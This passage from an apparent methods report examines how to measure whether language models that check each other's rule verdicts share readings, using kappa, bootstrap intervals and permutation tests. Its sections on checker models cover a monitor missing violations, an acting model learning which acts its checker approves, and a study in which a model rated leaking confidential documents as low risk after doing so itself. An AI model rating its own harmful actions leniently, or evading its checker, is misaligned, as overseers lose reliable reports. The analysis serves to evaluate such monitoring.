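4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

All the answers on a case, including repeats and answers to different wordings, have to be kept together in one row. Twenty answers from a model on each of 100 cases still make 100 cases, not 2,000. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Five small models, each given two styles of prompt, together cast ten votes on each pair of responses. Across repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant preference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

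The human baseline is uncertain too, because a different panel would have given a different baseline. Investigators can allow for this by also resampling panel members with replacement, keeping all of each member's verdicts together, and recalculating human-pair agreement. They should leave out pairs that match a person with themselves, because those pairs always agree.

### What happened when others added intervals

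Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.50. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in an influential 2021 study of image recognition.

With few trials and accuracy near 0% or 100%, the estimates were also too low on average. Error consistency is 0 whenever one classifier is right every time, and if a classifier makes few errors, a small resample can easily miss them all. Agreement on contested cases is subject to the same problem if a model nearly always answers "permitted". If it prohibits only two cases in 100, about 13% of resamples will contain neither, and kappa will then be 0 or undefined. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

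Klein and colleagues then added intervals to the 2021 study, which had compared 52 vision models with people on distorted photographs. Its main conclusion held: people were still more consistent with each other than the models were with people. The ranking of the models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second in consistency with people. Brain-Score's trial-by-trial answers were not available, so Klein and colleagues estimated its intervals by simulation.

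The same is likely to happen to a ranking of model pairs by kappa. If two unrelated pairs have kappas of 0.50 and 0.60 on 100 cases each, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.23. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80% probability would take roughly 1,100 contested cases. Having both pairs judge the same cases can reduce this number, provided the bootstrap calculates the difference within each resample.

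### Cases under the same rule

Cases under one rule are related, but all of these figures treat each case as separate evidence. If A and B both treat every contractor as part of the company, they will agree about the delivery firm, the repair workshop and the payment processor for that one reason. Thirty such cases provide little more evidence than the first few.

A formula from survey sampling shows the cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of models, but it works for groups of cases as well. If *n* observations have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they are worth

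*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose the 100 contested cases came from ten rules, with ten cases each, and that the models' agreement on two cases under the same rule had a correlation of 0.3. Each group would be worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent cases, and the whole set 27. The margin around a kappa of 0.50 would grow from 0.17 to 0.33.

Investigators should therefore resample whole rules, drawing them with replacement and keeping every case for each rule drawn. Covering more rules with fewer cases each is also a better use of the same effort. At the same correlation, twenty rules with five contested cases each would give about as much information as 45 independent cases.

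The worked example has only one rule, so its results apply to that rule alone. The investigator could group the cases by the phrase in dispute ("outside parties", "consent" or "customer information"), but three groups are too few for a bootstrap, because drawing three with replacement can produce only ten different samples.

Agreement can vary with the rule being read. In Han and Kim's study of Korean support conversations, agreement between providers on negated Korean rules was −0.05 for the criterion about a closing summary and 0.11 for the one about referrals. For seven of the other ten criteria, it was between 0.67 and 1.00. Each figure comes from only 12 cases, but the spread is very wide. Han and Kim resampled conversations and boundary cases but not the 12 criteria, so their intervals apply to new situations under the same criteria, but not to new criteria.

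The way investigators run the models can also make answers to different cases depend on each other. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern across questions when a model's answers were drawn independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Each case should therefore go to the model in a separate conversation with a new seed.

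### Pairs that share a model

Ten models form 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them. If one model answers erratically, all nine of its pairs will show low agreement. Treating the 45 pairs as independent makes any difference between groups of pairs look more certain than it is.

The problem grows with the number of models. Kim and colleagues analysed 349 models from one leaderboard, which form 60,726 pairs, and published standard errors as small as 0.001. Those errors are too small if the regression treats the pairs as independent. Resampling questions alone doesn't solve this problem. Kohli acknowledges that the published intervals apply to nine specific judges and another panel could give a different result.

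A permutation test avoids the difficulty by shuffling the developers' names among the models rather than among the pairs. Investigators first calculate how much more the same-developer pairs agree than the other pairs. They then repeatedly shuffle the names at random, recalculate the difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. Each model keeps all its verdicts, so an erratic model affects every shuffled result too.

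The test also requires a minimum number of models. Six models, two from each of three developers, can be paired off in only 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 ways. Even if the true pairing gave the largest difference, the p-value would be 1/15, or 0.067, which is above the usual 5% level. Eight models, two from each of four developers, can be paired off in 105 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is just under 0.01.

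A single unusual model can produce a result on its own. In Ali's comparison of 24 models, the strongest shared pattern, a preference for particular answer letters, depended on Llama-3.2-1B. Investigators should repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn.

### A test for shared origin

To find out whether A and B agree more because they are related, investigators could choose two models from each of four developers and give all eight the same contested cases in the same wordings. The models form 28 pairs, four of which share a developer. The correlation of remainders and the excess agreement are suitable measures for each pair because both allow for how people split on each case. For each measure, investigators would subtract the average for the other 24 pairs from the average for the four related pairs. A permutation test gives a p-value for this difference, and resampling the rules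 gives an interval.

If every developer contributes the same number of models, each model counts equally in the averages for related and unrelated pairs. A model that generally agrees less with others then lowers both averages by the same amount, so it doesn't bias the comparison. Differences in capability within pairs still can. If each developer supplies its best model and a much smaller one, every related pair will be mismatched in capability, while many unrelated pairs will be well matched, which could hide a real effect of shared origin. The best solution is to choose models of similar capability. Otherwise, investigators can include the difference in capability in a regression, but they have to measure capability on clear cases or an outside benchmark because contested cases have no right answers.

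Self-agreement limits how high kappa can go between two models. If two models prohibit equally often and their probabilities of prohibiting are perfectly correlated across cases, their expected kappa is the square root of the product of their self-agreement kappas. With Han and Kim's figures, this limit is about 0.79 for the two OpenAI judges and 0.93 for the two Anthropic ones. A kappa of 0.70 for both pairs would therefore mean that the OpenAI judges have more similar tendencies than the Anthropic judges. Dividing each pair's kappa by its limit puts the pairs on the same scale, but the result becomes unstable when self-agreement is low.

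Investigators without a human panel could estimate the baseline from the other models, as Tieman and Markou do. This estimate can't replace a human baseline for measuring the excess, but it is useful for comparing related with unrelated models, because agreement common to all the models cancels out.

### Evidence from questions with an answer key

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks whose questions have right answers, so it applies only indirectly to ambiguous rules. Two models may both get a chemistry question wrong because the calculation is long or because the same mistake is common online. Neither reason would explain why both models interpret "outside party" as excluding a delivery firm.

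Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models in 2025. Their 60% rate of matching wrong answers, described earlier, came from the Helm leaderboard. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions had more options, the rate was 42%, also well above chance.

Sharing a company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. The regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models. For the résumé ratings, a shared company had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

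Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each one only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Comparing models from different developers reduces the risk that one was trained from another, so the trend is hard to attribute to company ties alone. However, Jo and colleagues' results show how much such correlations can depend on how researchers adjust for question difficulty.

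Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so the higher scores need not be favouritism. Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the higher scores.

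### Newer models

Developers have since released several newer generations of models, and studies from 2026 give a less consistent picture of the effect of shared origin.

Kohli tested nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. This material is closer to ambiguous rules than most benchmarks are, because 100 people labelled each item and often disagreed. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The two same-company pairs averaged 0.436, only 0.047 more than the other pairs. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot responses, the gap between same-company and other pairs was 0.109.

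Human disagreement did not explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of human disagreement and shuffled each judge's errors within each level, which lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. Three levels are a coarse adjustment, since items within a level still differ in difficulty and in the answer people favour. The study also treats the majority's answer as correct, even on items that split people almost evenly.

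Hossain and colleagues used more recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini. On 400 RewardBench pairs, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. On 300 pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60 among GPT, Claude and Grok, and 0.32 among the Gemini models. Pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight one averaged only 0.07 on RewardBench. The difference in accuracy limits this correlation, but only to about 0.49, based on the published accuracies. These results suggest that similar capability matters more than a shared company, although six models are too few to be sure. The researchers used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, but those errors may be a poor guide to what leading models find difficult.

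Their study's comparison of model families is better understood as a test of self-agreement. The five small models came from five different families, so each same-family pair was one model answering under both prompts. Errors were less correlated within a family than across families on one data set (by 0.078) and more correlated on another (by 0.19). For such weak judges, changing the prompt can evidently matter as much as changing the model.

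*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that judges' errors were more correlated within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34). However, its 21 judges appear to differ in their prompts as well as their models, so some pairs within families may be the same model with different prompts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did not find that related models' numerical estimates were distinguishably more correlated than those of unrelated models.

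A model can favour a related model's answers without interpreting the rules the same way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested preferred responses written by models from their own family. Much of this preference was related to the probability the judge assigned to the response's text. A checker might therefore approve a related model's message partly because its style is familiar. Giving both models neutral, human-written descriptions of the cases keeps this effect out of the measurement.

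### The test on written rules

Han and Kim provide the most direct evidence, because their judges applied written rules without an answer key. They had an informal impression that judges from different providers disagreed more, and they fixed their hypothesis before collecting the data. Across all cases, kappa was only 0.005 higher for pairs from the same provider than for pairs from different providers (95% interval, −0.001 to 0.012), so the hypothesis was not supported. With English rules, average kappa was 0.745 for both kinds of pair.

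On the boundary cases alone, the gap was 0.021, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.039. Han and Kim treat this as a sensitivity analysis that does not change their conclusion. Still, the result is in the direction one would expect if related models share readings, since easy cases would dilute the difference. The evidence is weak because the study had only three same-provider pairs, too few for a permutation test to reach the 5% level, and the interval does not account for the choice of criteria. No people judged the boundary cases either, so nobody knows how many are contested.

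The effect would also be small in practice. When two verdicts are equally common, a gap of 0.021 in kappa is about one extra match in 100 cases. Investigators would need about 20,000 cases to detect it by comparing one related pair with one unrelated pair.

The gaps between related and unrelated pairs compare as follows. The studies use different measures, so the numbers show direction and rough size only.

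| Study | Material | Measure | Related minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Helm leaderboard | Same wrong answer, adjusted for accuracy | +2.2 points |
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | Correlation of errors | +0.047 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Paired chatbot responses | Correlation of errors | −0.02 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | Correlation of errors | +0.19 |
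| Han and Kim | Written rules, all cases | Kappa on verdicts | +0.005 |
| Han and Kim | Written rules, boundary cases | Kappa on verdicts | +0.021 |

A small gap could mean that models read rules independently, or that models from every company read them in much the same way, as most of the 26 models did on the disputed question in the Thai bar examination. Only a comparison with people can distinguish the two.

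### Causes that the comparison cannot separate

If related models agreed more than unrelated ones on contested cases, there could be several causes. Models from one developer usually share training text, instructions to human raters and written principles, and the developer may have trained a smaller model on a larger one's answers. If instead all pairs of models agreed more than pairs of people did, and by the same amount, the cause might be public web text that every developer uses, or similar methods of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models may also have learned from each other's published output.

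Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. If a study counts models with an undisclosed shared origin as unrelated, it will underestimate how much shared origin increases agreement.

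Some comparisons can narrow down why models agree. If two companies adapt the same open-weight base model, the two resulting models share their original training but not their post-training. Testing a model before and after post-training shows what that stage changes. Hossain and colleagues did this on a small scale by training three open-weight models further on judging tasks. The correlation between the models' errors fell by only 0.021, so this training did not produce the high correlations found in leading models. However, the training used only about 200 examples, and whether the correlation rose or fell depended on which models the researchers included. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found a stronger link between capability and similar mistakes in models trained to follow instructions, which is some evidence that post-training plays a role.

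Investigators could make the same comparisons with the furniture shop's rule. If two companies' versions of one base model both permitted sending the phone number to the driver, while the companies' other models disagreed, the base model would be the more likely source of that reading. A single case could show this pattern by chance, so investigators would have to find it across many contested cases and several base models.

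## What the result says about using one model to check another

The shop's owner needs to know how many violations model B will miss because it agrees with model A on contested cases, whatever the cause of that agreement. The copying probability gives a rough estimate. A high probability can be good or bad, depending on which verdict the models favour and on whether the owner wants a uniform policy or an independent check.

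### How many violations B misses

In the worked example, A permits 50 of the 100 contested acts. Suppose the owner, who has authority over the rule, would prohibit 20 of those 50. Suppose also that B copies A's verdict with probability *c* and otherwise permits half the time, whatever the owner would say. The number of violations B misses is then

20 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) / 2]

| Copying probability | Violations missed (of 20) | Violations caught | Objections to acts the owner would allow (of 30) |
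|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 2 | 3 |

The pair with a shared reading has a copying probability of 0.80, equal to its kappa, so B lets 18 of the 20 violations through.

To be useful, though, a checker needs a reading that differs from A's and also has some relation to the owner's. In every row, 40% of B's objections are correct, which is the share of violations among the 50 acts. When *c* is 0, B objects to 25 acts, and the owner would find as many violations by checking 25 of the 50 at random. If B's own verdicts instead matched the owner's 70% of the time, B would catch 14 violations at a *c* of 0 and fewer than three at 0.8.

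The formula fails if B's verdicts are not evenly divided. In the permissive version of the shared lean, where each model permits 90% of the contested cases, kappa is 0 and the formula predicts 10 missed violations, but B misses 18. It is safer to calculate B's approval rate directly from the four counts, by dividing the number of cases both models permit by the number A permits. This gives 45/50 for the shared reading, 81/90 for the shared lean and 25/50 for unrelated verdicts.

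Even that rate is an average over all the acts A permits, and B may approve the violations among them at a higher or lower rate. B's verdicts on the violations may also be linked. If all 20 violations consist of sending a phone number to a delivery firm, B's verdict on each one depends on how it reads "outside parties". B might then have a 90% chance of missing all 20 and a 10% chance of missing none, which still averages 18 misses, though the owner would never see exactly 18.

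The calculation also assumes that A's conduct matches its stated verdicts and that A does not change. If a developer trained A to produce acts that B approves, A could learn which acts B lets through, and the measured rate would no longer apply. The owner can check this most directly by ruling on a sample of the acts A permits, without seeing B's verdicts, and counting the violations that B approved. The sample has to be large, because missing 18 of 20 violations is compatible with a true miss rate from about 68% to 99%.

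### Which verdict the models favour

Two models may agree because both favour the reading that lets the acting model proceed. Suppose each permits 90 of the 100 contested cases, independently of the other. A attempts 90 acts and B approves 81 of them. If each prohibits 90 instead, A attempts ten acts and B approves one. Observed agreement, kappa and the excess are the same in both situations, but 81 contested acts go ahead in the first and only one in the second. Shared strictness also causes problems, such as undelivered tables, but customers will complain about those.

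The first test is to compare each model's rate of "permitted" with the panel's on the same cases. If the panel permits 50% and both models permit 90%, the models share a permissive lean. With 100 separate cases, a model's rate has to differ from the panel's by about ten points before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

Investigators can't assume they know whether a model will judge behaviour more harshly or more leniently than people do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' ratings of everyday norm violations with people's. All the open-source models overestimated how wrong the behaviour was, Claude underestimated it, and the other closed models were close to people. The open-source models also overestimated how socially appropriate the situations were, so some of the difference may come from how they use a rating scale.

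A habit of reading rules broadly doesn't determine whether a model will prohibit more or permit more either. In a study by He and colleagues, five models gave verdicts with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly, and with an instruction to read it narrowly. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' unguided verdicts tended to match the broad reading. But for the furniture shop, a broad reading of "customer information" prohibits more, while a broad reading of "consent" permits more.

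### The same case as actor and as outside judge

A may also judge an action permissively because A took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models rate the same action while varying where it appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own earlier reply, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply.

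Across ten models, ratings tended to be more favourable when the action was in the model's own reply. In a test on software patches, the chance that a working patch was rated higher than a faulty one was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. The opposite change was five to ten times less common. The bias was strongest for actions the model had generated itself, and often vanished when another model's work replaced them.

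Telling a model who wrote a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten judges it tested scored work higher when a label named them as the author than when it named someone else. Until researchers know why the results differ, it is best to leave authorship out of the case descriptions.

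Investigators can let A act in the simulated shop, ask for its verdict in the same conversation, and then ask for its verdict on the same act in a new conversation. They should compare these two verdicts, not A's conduct with its later verdict. A can judge its own acts only in cases where it chose to act, and in some of those it will have leaned towards "permitted" by chance, so a fresh verdict would look stricter than its conduct even without any bias.

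If model A permits more when it is acting than when it judges from outside, part of its leniency comes from its role. Model B isn't in that role as long as it sees each act in a new conversation, so it may catch some acts that A would also have condemned from outside. If A's verdicts are the same in both roles, and both models permit more than the panel, the leniency comes from how both models judge such cases, and changing roles won't help.

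### Uniform rules and independent checks

High agreement is a success for someone who wants a rule applied uniformly, because two customers with the same order should get the same treatment whichever model handles it. If the shared reading turns out to be wrong, the rule's owner can correct it once for every case. Models that differ unpredictably are harder to correct, and they treat people arbitrarily.

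He and colleagues take this view and tried two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to give the five judges an interpretive instruction, chosen from 12 that the researchers adapted from legal practice. On the five rules that had divided the judges most, they disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many of the 12 worked for a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few worked for the rule about desiring "solely" humanity's benefit.

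The other way was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one applied each under all 12 instructions, acting as 12 interpreters. The researchers kept wordings on which these interpreters agreed more. For five rules, average entropy on 5,000 unseen conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 bits to less than 0.10 bits.

Some of that gain may come from the new rules requiring less. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and its replacement only forbids promoting or condoning them. A reply about a spreadsheet plainly satisfies the second wording but arguably not the first. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the five chosen revisions. They did not judge any cases, so it is unknown whether people would also have agreed more under the new rules. He et al.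 acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

The same agreement should worry someone who wants an independent check, because when A and B share a wrong reading, no disagreement reveals the error to the owner. She can fix the reading for every case with one correction, but only if she learns that it is wrong. The two positions therefore conflict less if people regularly review some of the cases on which the models agree. Without that review, the case for uniformity depends on the shared reading being right.

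### Asking the panel again

Clarifying a rule can make models agree for different reasons, and a second round of human verdicts helps to distinguish those reasons. Suppose the panel splits evenly on the contested cases and the models agree on half of them. The rule's owner then adds a sentence about contractors, and the models' agreement rises to 95%.

| | Human-pair agreement | Agreement between models | Excess (points) |
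|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| After, if the panel now splits 95/5 | 90.5% | 95% | 4.5 |
| After, if the panel now splits 60/40 | 52% | 95% | 43 |

The rule has become clearer if people come to agree on its meaning along with the models. If only the models come to agree, they share a reading of the new sentence that people do not. People can come to agree when instructions improve, as the three researchers in Nakamura and colleagues' study did after a rewrite.

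New people should do the second rating, and a random half of them should judge the old wording. Some clear cases enter the contested set by chance, so a second panel would agree more even if the rule had not changed. The half judging the old wording shows how large this effect is. If the models receive an extra interpretive instruction, the people judging the new wording need it too.

Including clear cases and newly written ones also helps, because a sentence that settles the delivery dispute might start another about repair workshops. Finally, investigators have to compare the verdicts themselves, because both groups would show high agreement even if people converged on "prohibited" and the models on "permitted".

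### Defensible decisions instead of matching ones

A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong target. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, argue this about content moderation at Reddit, where both work. When the rules allow either decision on a post, scoring a model by its agreement with past moderators counts valid decisions as errors. They propose checking instead whether a decision can be derived from the rules.

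In this design, an auditing model receives a post, the site-wide and community rules, earlier decisions, and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post. It outputs its reasoning, a cited rule, and whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then classifies the decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the first two classes, and the Ambiguity Index is the share for which the rules could also support the opposite decision.

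O'Herlihy and Català applied the method to more than 193,000 past decisions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the auditor. In a random sample of 26,902, the model's F1 agreement with moderators was 45.7%, while the auditor found 92.3% of its decisions defensible, a gap of 46.6 points. In a second sample with more disputed posts, the figures were 54.3% and 87.3%, a gap of 33 points. When the model approved a post that moderators had removed, the auditor found the approval defensible about 80% of the time.

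The gap exaggerates the difference between the two approaches because F1 measures agreement only on removals, like the separate agreement on "prohibited" described earlier, while the Defensibility Index covers every decision. Suppose moderators and a model each remove 50 of 1,000 posts, with 25 removed by both. F1 is 50%, although the two agree on 95% of all posts. A gap of 45 points can therefore appear even if no rule is ambiguous. The 80% figure is better evidence for the argument, provided the auditor is right.

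The auditor, like any other checker, may read the rule the same way as the model it checks. If it also takes "outside parties" to exclude delivery firms, it will find that the rule supports sending the phone number. O'Herlihy and Català recognise this danger when the deciding and auditing models share an underlying model, and in one calibration Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did both jobs. Models from different companies can also make much the same errors, as the previous section showed.

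They offer four defences against the charge of circularity:

- They argue that an auditor which merely preferred the model's decisions would have produced a low index. This seems backwards, since such an auditor would approve more of them.
- Human ratings of 30 cases by 121 people had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This is the strongest defence, but 30 cases are too few to examine separately the ones that divide people.
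- The auditor found less ambiguity when it received more detailed rules. On 37,286 decisions from one community, the Ambiguity Index fell from 18.2% with rule titles alone to 7.4% with the full text. The auditor evidently responds to the text, but no people rated the same decisions under each version, so this is only the models' half of the test described above.
- A stability score agreed with the auditor's judgments of ambiguity. However, the score comes from the same auditor's probabilities, so it would reflect the same reading.

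Defensibility is also a lenient standard for a checker. On a contested case, a substantial part of the panel accepts each verdict, so an auditor that recognised both readings would pass nearly all of the 20 acts that the owner would prohibit. The question about the opposite decision is more useful because it can flag those acts for human review. O'Herlihy and Català propose automating only in communities with a high Defensibility Index and a low Ambiguity Index, with human review for the rest. But an auditor with a settled reading may fail to detect the ambiguity. The shop could test for this by counting how many of the 100 contested cases the auditor flags.

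### Why more models may not help

Adding checkers helps little if they all copy A on the same cases. Suppose the shop adds two checkers to B, and each of the three has a copying probability of 0.8. If any single objection stops an act, they miss 20 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³) = 16.5 violations, compared with 18 for B alone. If they decide by majority vote, they still miss 18.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the same problem. The researchers asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and took the majority answer to each, which was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although each question had three wrong options.

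The vote did beat the average model, which was right on about 75% of the questions. But if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors on equally hard questions, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues also note that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the group collectively "knows" the answers. That is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

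These questions have an answer key, so the result applies only indirectly to contested cases. Still, on the five questions that every model missed, the researchers attributed one error to ambiguity and another to a contested doctrine about when legal protection of life begins. No second group of lawyers answered the questions independently, so it is unclear whether lawyers would have split where the models were unanimous.

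Kohli could make that comparison because he had 100 human labels for each item. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, his nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, while ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Even when all nine judges agreed, they differed from the human majority on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven model families did not help. The shop would probably gain more from having a person review a sample of the acts that every model approves than from adding another model.

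### What a report should contain

A report of such a measurement should contain:

- the full wording of the rule, the source of the cases, and the instructions to people and models
- who sat on the panel, how many people judged each case, the threshold for a contested case, and every panel share
- the model versions, the number of wordings and repeats, each model's self-agreement, and how many answers were missing or ambiguous
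- the four counts for clear and contested cases separately
- kappa, human-pair agreement, the excess and the correlation of remainders on the contested cases, with intervals that allow for cases under the same rule
- each model's rate of "permitted" next to the panel's, and B's approval rate for the acts A permits
- A's verdicts on its own acts, both in the original conversation and in a new one
- the panel's and the models' verdicts before and after any change to the rule
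- how many of the acts that A permitted the person with authority over the rule would prohibit, and how many of those B approved
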